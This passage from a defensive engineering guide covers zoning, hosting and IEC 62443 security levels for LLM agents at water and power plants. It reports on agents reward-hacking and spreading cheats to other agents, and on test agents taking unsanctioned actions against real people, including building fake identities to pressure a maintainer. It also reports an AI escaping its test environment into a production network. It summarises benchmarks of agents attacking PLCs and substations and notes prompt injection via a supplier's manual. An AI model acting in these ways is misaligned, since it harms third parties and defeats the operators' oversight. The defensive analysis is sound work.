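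However, each extra zone costs money because it needs conduits, firewall rules and someone to maintain them, and a small waterworks may have two technicians for everything. A restricted segment of the business network is probably enough for an agent that only gives advice from exported data. The case for a dedicated zone is strong once the agent can send proposed changes to a control room, and stronger still once it can write setpoints.

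### Cloud, DMZ or on-site hosting

The owner can host the agent on a vendor's cloud servers, in the DMZ, or inside the control network. The owner can also split up the agent's parts, for example by running the planning software in the DMZ and the model server in the cloud.

| Place | Advantage | Main problem for containment |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's cloud | Access to large, current models without buying hardware | The plant depends on an external link and on software the owner can't fully inspect |
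| DMZ | The owner controls the planning software, and the plant's boundary stays between it and the controllers | Other DMZ systems may offer a way into the plant |
| Control network | The agent can keep working without the internet if the model also runs locally | A fault or compromise starts closer to the controllers |

IEC notes that when an external host such as a cloud service performs a function, the owner has to authenticate the service as well as encrypt the connection. The owner also has to establish that the service performs as expected, both at the start and over time. This is difficult with a language model because the vendor may replace it with a newer version at the same address. The connection will look the same, although the agent now responds differently to the same alarm. A contract can require a fixed version and notice of changes, but the owner still largely has to trust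 the vendor to comply.

CISA advises plants to make each segment self-sufficient, so that critical functions don't depend on external networks. The waterworks engineer can check this by disconnecting the cloud service during a planned test. The PLC should hold its last approved chlorine setpoint. If dosing stops, the agent has become part of the control loop, and a cloud outage can interrupt drinking water disinfection.

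CISA strongly recommends placing a jump host in the DMZ, a hardened computer that serves as the only entry point for remote administration. An agent on the same network segment would have direct network access to that computer. If the agent is also in the DMZ, the engineer should therefore divide the DMZ itself into zones and give the agent no path to the jump host.

Hosting on site doesn't guarantee that the plant's engineers are in control either. According to IEC, the company's IT department or an outside contractor may manage a cloud service that runs inside the owner's facilities. The specification also shows one physical computer running virtual machines (software that imitates separate computers) from several Purdue levels. If the agent runs on that computer too, the drawing may show three zones that share the same hardware and administrator account. An agent that can act on the process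 should run on its own physical computer.

For an agent that proposes or writes setpoints every few minutes, the planning software is usually best placed in the DMZ. A delay of a few seconds does no harm at that pace, and the strictest boundary remains between the agent and the controllers. A remote pumping station with an unreliable connection may need to host the software on site instead.

### Shared services can undo the separation

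Two zones may have no direct connection and still depend on the same login server. Many organisations use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and computers, to decide who can log in where. If the agent's zone and the control zone both trust the same Active Directory, anyone who gains control of it can create an account that both zones accept. The firewall between them will then treat the connection as legitimate and allow it.

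CISA describes how groups such as Volt Typhoon have stolen Active Directory credentials from business networks, and warns that intruders can use shared domains or credentials to move from there into OT. It advises against any direct trust relationship between the business and OT identity systems. If OT uses Active Directory at all, it should have an entirely separate installation. By the same reasoning, the agent's accounts shouldn't come from the system that authenticates control engineers.

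A historian can connect zones through the data it stores. Suppose one agent writes forecasts to the historian and another uses the stored values to recommend setpoints. A false forecast from the first agent can then affect the chlorine dose through the second, even though the two agents have no network connection. To prevent this, the engineer can keep measured and generated values in separate stores and give the agents write access only to the store for generated values.

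Engineering workstations are even riskier, because they hold the software that changes controller logic and often connect to PLCs in several zones. CISA lists compromised workstations among the attack paths that owners should consider. An agent with access to one effectively gains the combined access of every engineer who uses it. Backup servers, update servers and firewall configuration tools call for the same caution, since each can change many machines at once.

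An assessor can test a zone drawing by checking, for each of these services, which zones would act on a false instruction from it. If every zone would act on one from the login server, their separation protects against a network fault but not against someone who controls that server. The assessor should rate them as one zone for that threat.

The CISA guide takes its name from zero trust, an approach in which a system checks every access request, even from inside the network. Four months earlier, IEC had written that it was not yet clear whether the approach could be applied to industrial automation. The two publications are compatible in practice because both treat zero trust as an addition to zone boundaries. The CISA guide also acknowledges that segmentation alone is "not foolproof", because people bridge air gaps, misconfigure virtual networks and write overly permissive firewall rules.

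### How operators divide networks in practice

Data from the security company Forescout suggest that many networks are far from the textbook arrangement. Muncaster (2026), in *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface*, reports that Forescout analysed 47,700 network segments at organisations in several industries and sorted the devices in each into four categories: IT, OT, medical devices and other connected devices such as cameras. Only 13% of the segments with OT devices had no other category of device.

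The 13% figure measures which devices share an OT segment, not which connections a firewall blocks, so it doesn't mean that 13% of segments are isolated. A segment containing only PLCs may still accept connections from the whole office. A segment with PLCs and an operator's Windows computer might count as mixed, even if both belong in the same zone and a strict firewall surrounds them. The figure is better evidence of how many kinds of device might share a segment with an agent than of how much of the network the agent could reach.

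The average segment in the whole sample held 54 devices, and nearly half of the segments with OT or medical devices also contained ordinary IT and other connected devices. An engineer who installs an agent on an existing segment may therefore let it contact dozens of machines without crossing a boundary.

Some of those machines may not appear in any drawing. *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the security company Claroty searched data on more than 45 million devices at over 30,000 critical infrastructure sites. Claroty found 963 game consoles at industrial sites, 89.5% of them on production networks. 963 consoles is a small number for such a large sample, and Claroty rated only 30 of them as high risk. But a plant that doesn't know about a console on its production network may also have missed an old modem or a second network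 card.

Forescout and Claroty both sell security products, which gives them a reason to publicise gaps. Their findings still support having the engineer compare the zone drawing with traffic on the real network before installing an agent. CISA advises passive monitoring for this kind of inventory, because an active scan can knock old control equipment offline. It also advises owners to keep enforcing and checking segmentation as a policy, since the network may no longer match its drawing after a few months.

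### An illustrative example: 400 batteries

Zones can also limit how much equipment one agent commands. Suppose a company lets one agent schedule 400 grid batteries, each able to charge or discharge at 5 MW. All the batteries are discharging at full power, supplying 2,000 MW, when the agent mistakenly orders them all to charge at full power. The grid loses 2,000 MW of supply and gains 2,000 MW of demand, a swing of 4,000 MW.

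The European Union's 2017 guideline on electricity transmission system operation sets a reference incident of 3,000 MW for Continental Europe. The interconnected grid must hold enough fast reserve to cover a sudden imbalance of that size in either direction. By mistakenly reversing the batteries, the agent would cause an imbalance of 4,000 MW, a third larger than the reference incident and twice what switching them off would cause.

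Now the engineer divides the fleet into five zones of 80 batteries. Each zone has its own agent, login service and conduit, and no agent can send commands to another zone's batteries. The largest swing one agent can cause is 80 × 10 MW, or 800 MW.

| Zones that reverse together | Swing | Compared with 3,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 MW | Below |
| 2 | 1,600 MW | Below |
| 3 | 2,400 MW | Below |
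| 4 | 3,200 MW | Above |
| 5 | 4,000 MW | Above |

The comparison favors the company, because the grid's reserve also has to cover other failures, and a power station may already have tripped that evening. A swing of 800 MW concentrated in one region could also overload local lines long before it exhausted the continent's reserve.

The larger uncertainty is whether the zones fail independently. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of reversing its batteries during a particular storm. If the five chances are independent, the probability that at least four agents do so is about 5 × 0.01⁴, or one in 20 million. If a tenth of these mistakes instead have a cause that affects all five agents, that probability is at least 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000, which is about 20,000 times higher. In this invented example, shared causes account for almost all of the risk. Reliability engineers use the same kind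 of calculation for backup pumps that share a power supply.

### Failures that cross zone boundaries

Five copies of the same model share an obvious cause of failure. If all five receive the same unusual weather warning and the model tends to misread it, they may all make the same mistake at the same time. Randomness in the model's output may change the wording of its reasoning without changing the decision. Firewalls between the zones can't prevent this, because the copies can fail together without exchanging any messages.

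The company could use different models in different zones, but this wouldn't remove every shared cause of failure. If a price feed reports the evening price with the wrong sign, charging will look profitable to any competent model. The zones also need independent data, or at least a check against a second source. The company should install updates in one zone at a time and wait before updating the next, so that a faulty version reaches 80 batteries instead of 400.

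Failures can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The agents were told not to tailor their code to the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

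In the main team experiment, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

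Rejecting the cheat only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record cheated too. This suggests that a plant's conduit should do more than refuse a bad command, because other agents may learn from the command if it stays in a record they read.

The results also give some support for keeping agents' memories separate. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When the second problem went to a new agent that had seen only its predecessor's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. Restarting an agent with limited notes may therefore remove much of what it has picked up from others, although the notes could still pass some of it on.

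Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for one OpenAI model and from 9% to 86% for another. Using several models could therefore prevent some joint failures, but the same record can still influence different models in the same way.

These experiments give an engineer a reason to include shared records, chat channels and common memories in the zone drawing. If the five battery agents all read one log of successful bids, the log is a communication channel between five supposedly separate zones. But the experiments used programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show how often agents in a power company would start to game their checks. They also don't measure how often identical models make the same honest mistake.

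Designing a system to isolate agents does not guarantee that they are isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

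## How skilled an intruder the design must assume

An outsider who compromises an installed agent doesn't have to break into the plant, because the agent already sits in a zone with working credentials and at least one conduit. How strict that conduit must be depends on what the intruder can do from there. Engineers have usually estimated this from the skill of the likely attacker, who might be a resentful employee or a foreign intelligence service with its own control engineers. An LLM agent complicates the estimate because its model may supply skill the attacker lacks. Someone who knows nothing about PLCs could hide an instruction in a supplier's manual and rely on the model to work out the technical details when the agent reads it.

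### From the office network to the plant

In October 2026, the US consulting firm Booz Allen let AI models attack an isolated OT laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised perimeter, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment.

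An on-call engineer would arrive far too late to stop an intrusion at that speed. But the 16-minute figure comes from Booz Allen's laboratory network, and another network could have more or stricter boundaries. Eight scenarios are also too few to show that the agent is reliable, since one that succeeds 70% of the time would complete eight in a row about once in 17 tries.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested advanced models on "Cooling Tower", a cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model could not complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure showed little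 about its skill with industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not complete the range either, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. AISI estimates that this attack would take people 20 hours.

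For a plant owner, the change between April and May matters more than either score, because a zone design may stay in place for many years. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year. AISI warns that the trend is not a forecast, but the two newest models in its May analysis were well above the trend.

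### The intrusion at a Mexican water utility

*AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes a real-world case in which an unknown intruder compromised several Mexican government organisations with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models between December 2025 and February 2026. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. Dragos analysed more than 350 items that another firm, Gambit Security, had recovered from the campaign, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

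The intruder entered the utility's office network in January and used Claude to survey it. According to Dragos, the intruder had not set out to attack a control network and showed no meaningful knowledge of one. Claude still found a server that linked plant systems to office systems, and correctly identified it as a possible way into the plant. Claude found the server in hours, much faster than a person typically would have.

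Claude's automated attempts to log in to the gateway failed, and Dragos found no further evidence that anyone had breached the control network. Although the office network was badly compromised, a single password kept the intruder out of the gateway. A plant's own agent might already have such a password if its job includes reading from a similar gateway. An intruder who compromised that agent would then start with the access that the Monterrey intruder failed to get.

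Dragos concluded that AI had saved the intruder time and effort without providing any new capability specific to industrial systems. Dragos had not seen AI agents disrupting infrastructure on their own in real attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports that a few months later, in an August advisory, CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI to generate scripts for exploiting Siemens controllers. The targets included water and energy systems. This was somewhat worse than the Monterrey intrusion, where AI had helped an intruder find the edge of the control network, because attackers were now using AI against the controllers themselves.

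### Tools can matter more than the model

An intruder inside a control network still has to work out what each device does and how to communicate with it. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five AI models on this work in digital substations, the points in a power grid where protective relays and circuit breakers exchange measurements and commands over a network. Of the 81 tasks, 30 required the agent to interpret configuration files, 30 to analyse recorded network traffic, and 21 to interact with live virtual devices. On the live tasks, the evaluation software could check the device's internal state, so an agent could not pass just by reporting success.

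GPT-5.1 did best, with 86.4% overall. The models were good at reading files but much worse at changing the state of a live device, unless they also had tools made for substation protocols. These are the success rates on the live tasks:

| Model | General tools only | With substation tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
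| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |

Qwen3.5 with the special tools did much better than GPT-5.1 without them. An outside attacker would have to build or obtain such tools, but an owner who wants an agent to work with substation equipment will probably install them, so the right-hand column is the better guide for a compromised plant agent. The devices were virtual, with no power flowing through them, so the benchmark didn't measure effects on a grid. Newer models have since overtaken all five, though.

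Booz Allen found a similar effect in an ordinary IT network. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion at first, but the gap closed when the company gave other models a low-cost harness, the software that turns a model into an agent. According to ExecutiveBiz, Booz Allen concluded that the individual model is no longer the right unit for assessing risk. An assessor who asks only which model a vendor uses will therefore miss much of what determines the agent's skill.

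### A valid write and a lasting effect

A controller may accept a command without any harm to the process. The command may change a value that nothing uses, or the control loop may correct the disturbance within seconds. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents that get a command accepted go on to harm the process.

They connected four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers to simulated processes, including a single tank, a heater and a set of four linked tanks. The PLCs were real and ran working control programs. The agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful objective and limited feedback. It did not receive the controller's protocol, its program or a list of what its stored values meant. It had one hour and 100 actions. Five models each attempted every combination of controller and process three times,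 which made 240 runs. Fixed rules, applied to independent records, determined how far each run got:

| Stage reached | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's communication service | 191 |
| Read valid data from it | 142 |
| Had a write accepted | 141 |
| Wrote to a value used by the control loop | 137 |
| Kept the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Kept it in the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

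The attack success rate was 59% if every accepted write counts as a success, and 31% if only lasting effects count.

Most failed runs stopped at one of two points. The first was reading from the controller, which the agent never managed in 98 runs. Nearly every run could read from two of the PLCs, but only 12 of 60 could read from each of the others. Of the 142 runs that could read, 141 could also write. The second point was the process, where the agent had to overcome a control loop that was still counteracting its changes. There, 62 runs changed a relevant value without reaching the objective. Among runs that changed a relevant value, 25 of 34 succeeded with the single tank. With the four linked tanks, where the agent had to keep one tank very full and another about half full, 11 of 33 did.

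Success rates varied widely between models. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once with all 16 combinations of controller and process, but in all three attempts with only nine of them. A designer should plan for the best model's results, because an attacker who can choose a model will choose one that works.

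A plant agent with a setpoint tool would not face the first obstacle, because its owner has already set up the connection. GPT 5.5 produced the lasting effect in 38 of the 40 runs in which it wrote to a value used by the control loop. That 95% rate is closer to the risk from a compromised setpoint-writing agent than the overall 31% is, at least if the agent's conduit accepts any value.

Zhou and colleagues also repeated 90 runs with richer data about the process, and the number of lasting effects rose from 38 to 57. An agent that reads the historian may have years of such data. Zhou and colleagues recommend that access to detailed monitoring data not automatically include permission to write. This is a reason for the waterworks to have one agent analyze past chlorine readings and another set the dose.

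The benchmark may overstate the danger to a well-protected plant. Its control programs did not protect against some harmful states. In the heating process, for example, temperatures were harmful from 130°C, but the protective trip acted only above 135°C. No operator was watching, and the benchmark did not test defences or measure damage to equipment. But it may also understate what an intruder could do, because a real one might have weeks instead of an hour. It also counted a model's refusal to attack as a failure, although a model that refuses may still have the skill to attack.

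### Taking over the controller itself

The PLCBench agents used communication functions that the controllers offered to anyone on the network. Taking over a controller's own software, by contrast, usually requires an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. Researchers at Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing exploit from one model of WAGO PLC to another. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reports that the work left the device permanently unusable.

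Disabling the PLC would be a failure for an attacker who wanted to control it quietly. But at a waterworks, a disabled PLC can stop the chlorine pump, so the owner can't treat a clumsy attempt as harmless. The cost would hardly deter a criminal group. The experiment suggests that in 2026 this kind of attack still took more effort than sending commands to a PLC that accepts them, though one experiment on one family of controllers can't show how often such attacks succeed.

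AI models vary widely in how well they plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that the security company Frenos asked ten unnamed models to work out complete attack plans from information about industrial targets. In 2,520 attempts, three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three models that the researchers considered to be at the frontier succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. The best US open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, succeeded 5.2% of the time. A model's general reputation is evidently a poor guide to this skill. However, Frenos scored plans, and a plan that looks complete may fail on a real controller.

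### What the tests leave out

Few of these tests included anyone trying to stop the agent. AISI says its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger alerts. In a real control room, an operator might notice a tank filling for no apparent reason and shut a valve by hand.

The lack of defenders probably affects the results more for outside attackers than for a compromised plant agent. An outsider has to scan the network and try passwords, which a monitoring system can recognise. The plant's own agent already connects to the historian every few minutes with the right password, so its traffic may look normal until the chlorine level changes. Process alarms still work against it, but many signs of an intrusion are missing.

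Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Booz Allen introduced a product for diverting AI attackers alongside its August report, and Frenos, Forescout and Dragos all sell security products or services. The most alarming result, success in every scenario, comes from one of these companies. Success rates were lower in research by universities and the UK government. PLCBench, the university study, reports 31% overall, and the UK government found a rate of 3 in 10 for the best model on Cooling Tower. However, agents completed whole attacks in both 
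studies, and GPT 5.5 reached 79% on PLCBench. Dragos gave one of the more restrained accounts, despite having a reason to emphasise the threat.

AI speeds up defenders' work too. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) used an AI system to recreate an attack of more than 100 steps in a simulated test for a water treatment plant, so that its researchers could improve the plant's defences. This took three hours instead of the weeks it would typically take. A plant with access to such a system could test its defences far more often, though a small utility may have nobody to run the tests or fix any weaknesses.

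### Agents told to attack and agents that go wrong

In all the laboratory studies, people told the agents to attack or to plan an attack, so the results apply most directly to compromised agents. The studies can't show how often an agent with an ordinary task would start to behave like an intruder. An installed agent that confuses milligrams with micrograms will send the wrong value by the usual path without trying to evade controls, and a simple range check will stop it.

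There is some evidence that agents can use such skills against targets nobody gave them. AISI ran one cyber challenge with several models, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve the code. All the attempts failed. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a worse incident from July, in which an AI model left its test environment and broke into the production network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

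The agents in both incidents were taking part in cyber security tests, so they already had a reason to look for weaknesses. An agent that adjusts chlorine doses has much less reason to, so 10 in 122 is not a sound estimate of the chance that a plant agent attacks its own network, which may be far lower. But the incidents weaken the argument that an agent will use its skill only on its assigned task. If a plant agent games its goal and a conduit blocks it, the designer can't assume that it will lack the skill to look for a way around.

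### Assumptions by role and access

The assumed skill should depend on the agent's access as well as its model, because access can replace skill. For example, an intruder with a working tool for changing setpoints doesn't need to identify the controller's protocol. The table gives cautious assumptions for the kinds of agent an owner might install. These are judgements based on the evidence above, and no standard prescribes them.

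| Agent's role and access | What an intruder gains | Skill to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser using exported data, with no path to the plant | A position in the office network, and readers who trust its advice | Able to find and recognise a gateway to the control network within hours |
| Proposer in the DMZ | Detailed process data and a channel to operators | Expert at crossing network boundaries, within minutes, and able to make a harmful proposal look reasonable |
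| Setpoint writer | A working connection to the process | An engineer who knows the process and can find the most harmful combination of permitted values |
| Agent with access to engineering workstations or control logic | The means to change or disable controllers | A well-funded team with specialists in the plant's equipment |
| Learning controller with fixed sensors and valves | Control of those valves | Whatever skill the intruder brings, since the controller adds none |

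The proposer's row goes somewhat beyond the published results, since no study above tested whether an agent could get an operator to accept a bad setpoint. But an agent that can work out which values harm a process has most of the knowledge it needs to write a plausible explanation for them. The assumption in the fourth row is higher than the WAGO experiment might seem to justify, because an intruder on an engineering workstation may not need an exploit.

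Choosing a weaker model reduces the skill that the design must assume, but only for some attacks. An attacker who uses prompt injection relies on the installed model, which may be too weak to carry out the attack. An attacker who steals the agent's credentials can connect a stronger model. AI companies' restrictions on their models give limited protection against this, because AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier. An owner should therefore assume at least the skill of the best current models, and review the assumption every year.

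A small waterworks may reasonably object that it can't afford defences against an expert team, and that nobody has yet documented an AI agent poisoning a town's water. Its owner can lower the requirement by moving the agent to a higher row in the table, for example by taking away its setpoint tool. If the owner keeps the tool, the assumed skill becomes one of the inputs for choosing a security level from 1 to 4.

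## Setting target security levels for an agent's zone and its conduits

The engineer chooses a target security level (SL-T) for each zone and conduit, which is the protection it must reach on a scale from 1 to 4, based on how skilled an intruder the owner expects. The target determines which technical requirements from part 3-3 of ISA/IEC 62443 apply there. This works well for keeping outsiders out of an agent's zone, but much less well for limiting an agent already inside with valid permissions.

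### Levels 1 to 4

The standards define each level by the kind of violator it should withstand. Braband's *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) lists the definitions, and Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* adds typical violators.

| Level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Typical violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – | Someone who makes a mistake |
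| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Few | Generic | Low | Cybercriminal, lone hacker |
| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate | Hacktivist or terrorist group |
| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High | Nation state |

In these definitions, skills, resources and motivation rise together. Prompt injection can separate them, because an attacker with little money and low motivation may be able to use the agent's industrial skills. This attacker fits level 2 by resources and motivation, but level 3 by skills. A cautious engineer will choose level 3, because controls designed for generic skills may not stop an expert attack, even from someone with few resources.

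An agent's honest mistakes best fit level 1, which covers coincidental violations. A misaligned agent doesn't clearly fit any row. It may have expert skills, but the closest equivalent to motivation is how persistently it would pursue an unintended goal, and that is hard to estimate.

### Target, capability and achieved levels

The capability level (SL-C) is the most protection a product or system can provide when properly configured. The achieved level (SL-A) is the protection the finished installation provides. Part 3-3 defines only capability levels, according to IEC's scope statement. Targets come from the risk assessment in part 3-2, and the engineer looks for products with enough capability to meet them.

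Suppose an owner sets a target of 3 for a conduit and buys a gateway with a capability of 3. If the installer doesn't change the default password, the achieved level will be lower. If the gateway has a capability of only 2, the owner may still reach the target with a compensating countermeasure, another control that makes up for the missing feature. IEC considers this option particularly important for existing plants, where old equipment may stay in use for many years. An assessor has to compare the achieved level with the target, which takes on-site tests as well as product certificates.

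### Seven numbers instead of one

An owner can set a single number as the target, but a zone rarely needs the same level of protection in every respect. The standards therefore also allow a vector of seven numbers, one for each foundational requirement. The first three numbers cover identification and authentication, use control and system integrity. The fourth is for the confidentiality of data and the fifth for restrictions on where data may flow, while the last two cover the response to events and the availability of resources. In one of IEC's examples, (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3), the zone needs strong identification, use control, integrity and availability, but little protection for the confidentiality of its data.

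Each security level brings in specific requirements from part 3-3. For identification, level 1 requires the system to identify people but not software, so a plant can meet it without being able to recognise its own agent. Level 2 requires the system to identify software too, and level 3 requires a unique identity for each program.

### The detailed risk assessment

Part 3-2 requires the team to assess each zone and conduit whose initial risk is too high. The first six steps lead to the target:

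1. *Identify threats.* The team lists who or what could cause harm, with what capability, by what path and to which assets. IEC includes accidents in its definition of a threat source, so the waterworks can list the agent's own decimal errors beside a malicious supplier's manual.
2. *Identify vulnerabilities.* For example, the chlorine PLC may accept commands from any sender, or the agent's account may be able to write other setpoints.
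3. *Determine consequence and impact.* In IEC's example, the consequence is a spill, and the impact is a fine of $100,000 plus $25,000 in clean-up costs.
4. *Estimate the unmitigated likelihood*, which is the likelihood before any cyber security countermeasures.
5. *Combine impact and likelihood* into an unmitigated risk, usually with a risk matrix.
6. *Set the target security level.*

The team then compares the unmitigated risk with what the owner will tolerate, takes existing countermeasures into account, and estimates the risk that remains. If that is still too high, the team adds countermeasures, unless the owner decides to accept or transfer the risk. Finally, the team documents the results. Because the team sets the target before considering existing countermeasures, a good firewall can help the plant meet the target but can't lower it.

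In 2016, engineers had no agreed way to turn an assessed risk into a level, according to Braband. The August 2015 draft of part 3-2 offered an example. It rates likelihood (L) and impact (I) from 1 to 5, multiplies them to get the risk R, and treats a risk of 4 as tolerable:

R = L × I

SL-T = the smaller of 4 and ⌊R/4 − 1/4⌋

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Take the advice-only agent at the waterworks, and suppose the team rates the impact of false advice as major (4) and its likelihood as possible (3). The risk is 12, and 12/4 − 1/4 = 2.75, so the target is 2. For the agent that writes setpoints, the team rates a chlorine overdose as critical (5). The target then depends entirely on the likelihood:

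| Likelihood of the overdose | Risk | Target level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, remote | 5 | 1 |
| 2, unlikely | 10 | 2 |
| 3, possible | 15 | 3 |
| 4, likely | 20 | 4 |
| 5, certain | 25 | 4 |

Because there are so few data on how agents fail, the team would largely be guessing which row applies, and the guess can produce any level from 1 to 4. If the team assumes that the overdose will happen, as in the initial assessment, the level is always 4.

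Braband, who worked for Siemens' rail business, had more basic objections. The ratings only rank the categories, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. In a similar scoring scheme, two scenarios with the same score could differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand. The draft didn't justify its tolerable risk of 4, and it produced one number, although the standard requires seven. It also treated a security level as an amount of risk reduction, while the rest of the series defines levels by type of attacker.

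That last objection is especially serious for an agent. If an agent is likely to make a decimal error and the impact would be critical, the formula gives level 4. The plant would then buy defences against a nation state, and most of them would not help with decimal errors.

The formula was only an example in a draft. The 2020 IEC edition has an informative annex with several sample risk matrices, and owners can use their own. Braband's alternative keeps the matrix but drops the arithmetic. The team starts with level 1 for all seven requirements and checks whether each threat scenario is tolerable. If a scenario depends on weak logins and loose permissions, the team raises the first two levels to 2 and checks all the scenarios again. If another depends on altered data, the team raises the third level. The team still has to use judgement, but it can give a reason for every level.

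### Two zones at one waterworks

Suppose the waterworks has two agents. One is an adviser that reads exported measurements and control diagrams and explains alarms to staff. It uses a model in a vendor's cloud and has no path to the plant. The other agent runs in the DMZ and changes the chlorine setpoint every few minutes. The targets below are reasonable judgements, but another engineer might set some of them one level higher or lower.

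| Requirement | Adviser's zone | Setpoint agent's zone |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | 2: the system has to identify the agent's software, which level 1 doesn't require | 3: staff need to tell this agent's requests from those of every other program |
| Use control | 2: permissions tied to roles let only administrators change the agent's instructions | 3: a central audit trail helps staff trace a bad setpoint back to its cause |
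| System integrity | 2: the agent reads outside documents, so the zone needs malware checks at its entry points | 3: staff need an automatic warning if someone alters the agent's software |
| Data confidentiality | 3: the control diagrams would help an expert plan an attack | 2: the zone holds measurements but no diagrams |
| Restricted data flow | 3: containment depends on having no path to the plant, so a failed firewall has to block all traffic | 3: the same, and staff must be able to cut all outside connections |
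| Timely response to events | 2: continuous monitoring starts at this level | 3: monitoring tools need direct access to the logs, because a wrong dose can reach customers before anyone reads them |
| Resource availability | 1: staff can work without the adviser | 2: the PLC holds its last setpoint if the agent stops, but staff need a verified backup to restore a clean version |

The target security level vectors are (2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1) for the adviser's zone and (3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 2) for the setpoint agent's. The setpoint agent's levels are mostly higher, but the adviser's zone needs level 3 for confidentiality, compared with 2 for the setpoint agent's. The adviser's confidentiality level can drop to 2 if the owner stops giving it control diagrams.

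The conduit between the setpoint agent and the controllers needs a vector of its own, (3, 4, 3, 1, 3, 3, 3):

- *Identification and authentication, 3.* An old PLC may be unable to check who sent a command, so the conduit has to recognise the agent on its behalf.
- *Use control, 4.* Only level 4 requires the ability to demand two approvals for actions that could seriously affect the process. The owner can apply this to any setpoint outside the usual range. Level 4 also requires proof of which program sent a command.
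- *System integrity, 3.* Cryptographic checks reveal whether someone changed 0.8 to 8 on the way.
- *Data confidentiality, 1.* The chlorine setpoint isn't much of a secret.
- *Restricted data flow, 3.* The conduit blocks everything the owner hasn't expressly allowed, and it blocks all traffic if the boundary device fails.
- *Timely response to events, 3.* Staff need to learn quickly about refused requests as well as accepted ones.
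- *Resource availability, 3.* An agent stuck in a loop could send thousands of requests. At this level, the system has to prevent any program from overloading another network.

### Why a higher level doesn't limit the agent

Raising every target security level for the setpoint agent's zone to 4 would mainly protect the agent from other people. Outsiders would find it harder to log in to the zone, alter the software or steal credentials. But the agent already has an account and a working tool, so it could request a setpoint of 8 as easily as before. The higher levels wouldn't prevent the agent's errors or misalignment, and they would prevent only some kinds of compromise, because a malicious instruction in a supplier's manual arrives by a permitted path.

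A security level mostly measures how hard a permission is to bypass, not how much it allows. Two conduits can both meet (3, 4, 3, 1, 3, 3, 3) even if one accepts chlorine setpoints from 0.5 to 1.0 milligrams per litre and the other accepts setpoints up to 10.

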